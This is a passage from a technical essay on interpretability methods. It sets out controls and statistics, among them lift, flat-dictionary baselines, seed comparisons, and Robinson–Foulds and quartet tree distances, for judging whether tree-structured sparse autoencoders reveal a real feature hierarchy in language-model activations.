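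The parent-child links could still be links between copies of the same feature. The finer autoencoder has to reconstruct the same activations as the coarser one, so it may learn many of the coarse features again. A copy is the best match for its original and fires on the same tokens, so it looks like a perfect child. The analyst should therefore repeat the comparison without pairs in which each feature fires on nearly all of the other's tokens.

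Random reassignment is an unfair test of gated designs. Each child was trained with a particular parent, and a new parent would switch it off on most of the tokens where it is useful. Reconstruction would collapse even if the original tree were arbitrary. One remedy is to retrain the autoencoder with the random tree held fixed and compare its final error with that of the learned tree after the same number of steps. The retraining must start from the trained features, because features have no meanings at the start of training and a random tree is then as good as any other.

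An ablation by Luo and colleagues suggests that features adapt readily to the tree they are given. Fixing the assignments early in training raised the number of wrong predictions only from 21.3 to 24.2. Those assignments were based on similarity, so a fully random tree would probably do worse.

Gated designs also allow a test that needs no retraining. The analyst computes each child's strength before the gate and measures how often the parent fires on the tokens where the child would have fired. Dividing by the parent's overall firing rate gives the lift, which is about 1 for an unrelated parent. A parent that fires on 20% of tokens can't have a lift above 5, while one that fires on 0.5% can reach 200. Lift therefore reveals parents that cover their children only because they fire on many other tokens.

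### Scoring a flat dictionary on the same activations

A flat dictionary trained on the same activations serves as a control, because no loss or gate in its training favours a tree. The analyst matches features in both dictionaries to the same outside list of concepts and scores both sets. If the flat dictionary's columns also group biology with physics, the tree-based training can't be the only cause of the grouping. If only the tree-trained columns do, class means can help to decide whether the grouping comes from the activations or from the training.

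The two dictionaries need comparable capacity. An expert autoencoder with 16,384 parents and 16 children each has about 262,000 children, and up to 64 features fire on each token. A flat autoencoder with 16,384 features and 32 active would reconstruct worse for reasons unrelated to hierarchy. The closest flat comparison has the same total number of columns as the expert autoencoder and 64 active features, though it will take far more compute to train.

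### Comparing the trees from different seeds

Retraining the same design from different random starting weights, or seeds, tests whether the tree is a stable property of the activations and design. The features also change between seeds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that two flat dictionaries of 131,000 features, trained from different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. If each feature reappeared independently at that rate, both members of a parent–child pair would reappear only 9% of the time.

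In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report that stable features, the ones that reappear across training runs, carry most of the information needed for reconstruction, while unstable ones respond mainly to rare surface forms of words. They also found that groups of unstable features can span the same low-dimensional subspace in different runs. A family could therefore be reproducible even if its children are not. For the expert autoencoder, the analyst could compare the small subspaces that matched parents use, as well as the children inside them.

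Two trees must have the same leaves to be compared, so the analyst either keeps only the features that match between them or assigns each concept from an outside list to the feature that detects it best. Matching features by whether they fire on the same text is safer than matching them by their decoder columns, because the dictionary's design controls the distances between those columns.

Suppose two seeds each give a tree whose leaves are biology, physics, chemistry, tennis, cricket and golf. Both separate the sciences from the sports and pair tennis with cricket. Seed A pairs biology with physics, while seed B pairs biology with chemistry. Removing an internal edge splits the leaves into two groups, and each tree has three such splits.

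| Split from the remaining leaves | Seed A | Seed B |
|---|---|---|
| biology, physics | yes | no |
| biology, chemistry | no | yes |
| biology, physics, chemistry | yes | yes |
| tennis, cricket | yes | yes |

The Robinson–Foulds distance counts the splits that occur in only one of the two trees. Here it is 2, out of a maximum of 6. There are 105 ways to join six leaves in a tree whose internal nodes all have three edges. The average distance of these trees from seed A's tree is 5.26, but 7 of them are at a distance of 2 or less, so a random tree would agree this well about 7% of the time. Even a perfect match would occur by chance about 1% of the time, so six features are too few for strong evidence from one pair of seeds.

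The quartet distance counts the sets of four leaves that the two trees pair up differently. Of the 15 possible sets, the trees disagree only on the three that contain all the sciences and one sport, so the distance is 3. A random tree pairs any four leaves correctly a third of the time, so the expected distance is 10. Five of the 105 possible trees have a distance of 3 or less.

Quartet distance is usually the better choice for large trees, because one misplaced feature can raise the Robinson–Foulds distance to its maximum. In a chain-like tree with 100 leaves, moving a single leaf from one end to the other changes all 97 splits. The same move changes the grouping of at most 4% of the sets of four leaves, because the rest don't include that leaf.

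The expected distance for random trees changes when parents have many children, because four leaves may then have no pairing. In the earlier example of 20 flat families of five, 77% of the sets of four have no pairing. For two such trees with unrelated families, about 59% of the sets would be unpaired in both, and counting those as agreement would make the trees look similar. It is better to compare the trees only on sets that at least one of them pairs up. The analyst can then estimate the agreement expected by chance by shuffling one tree's leaf names many times, which keeps its shape.

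Agreement above that level still doesn't prove a hierarchy, because both runs use the same assignment rule, which might group features by frequency or leftover error each time. Repeating the seed comparison on the shuffled activations helps check for this. If the trees agree across seeds on the real activations but not on the shuffled ones, that is good evidence that the activations determine the grouping.

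### When the tree is only a useful assumption

Researchers who build tree-trained dictionaries could reply that a prior can be useful without being true. Paulo and Belrose take a similar view of flat dictionaries, whose features they call a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of what the model really uses. By that standard, a design is worth using if it reconstructs activations better, takes less compute to train or is easier to read.

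The reply is reasonable, and the papers partly support it. The expert autoencoder gives better reconstruction for little extra computation. At its finest level, HSAE explained 71.0% of the variance, against 71.2% for a separate autoencoder, and its absorption score was half as large (0.078 against 0.156). It was slightly better at finding known concepts (0.873 against 0.855) and slightly worse at removing spurious correlations (0.324 against 0.338). Tree SAE has better reconstruction than the TopK and Matryoshka autoencoders, but more dead features.

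A dictionary trained with a built-in tree can be useful without showing that the network arranges its features in a tree. Suppose objects come in two sizes and ten colours, and any colour can occur with either size. A flat dictionary needs 12 features. A tree with size at the top needs two parents and 20 children, because every colour has to appear under both sizes. Both can reconstruct the activations exactly with two active features per object. The tree might be easier to browse, but a reader could wrongly conclude from it that the network sorts objects by size before colour.

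Comparing the children's columns across parents can reveal that the dictionary has fitted a tree to crossed attributes. If the activation is the sum of a size vector and a colour vector, each parent's column is its size vector plus the average colour vector, and each child's column is its colour vector minus that average. The column for red is then identical under large and small. Many near-identical children under different parents therefore suggest crossed attributes, even if the dictionary reconstructs the activations well.
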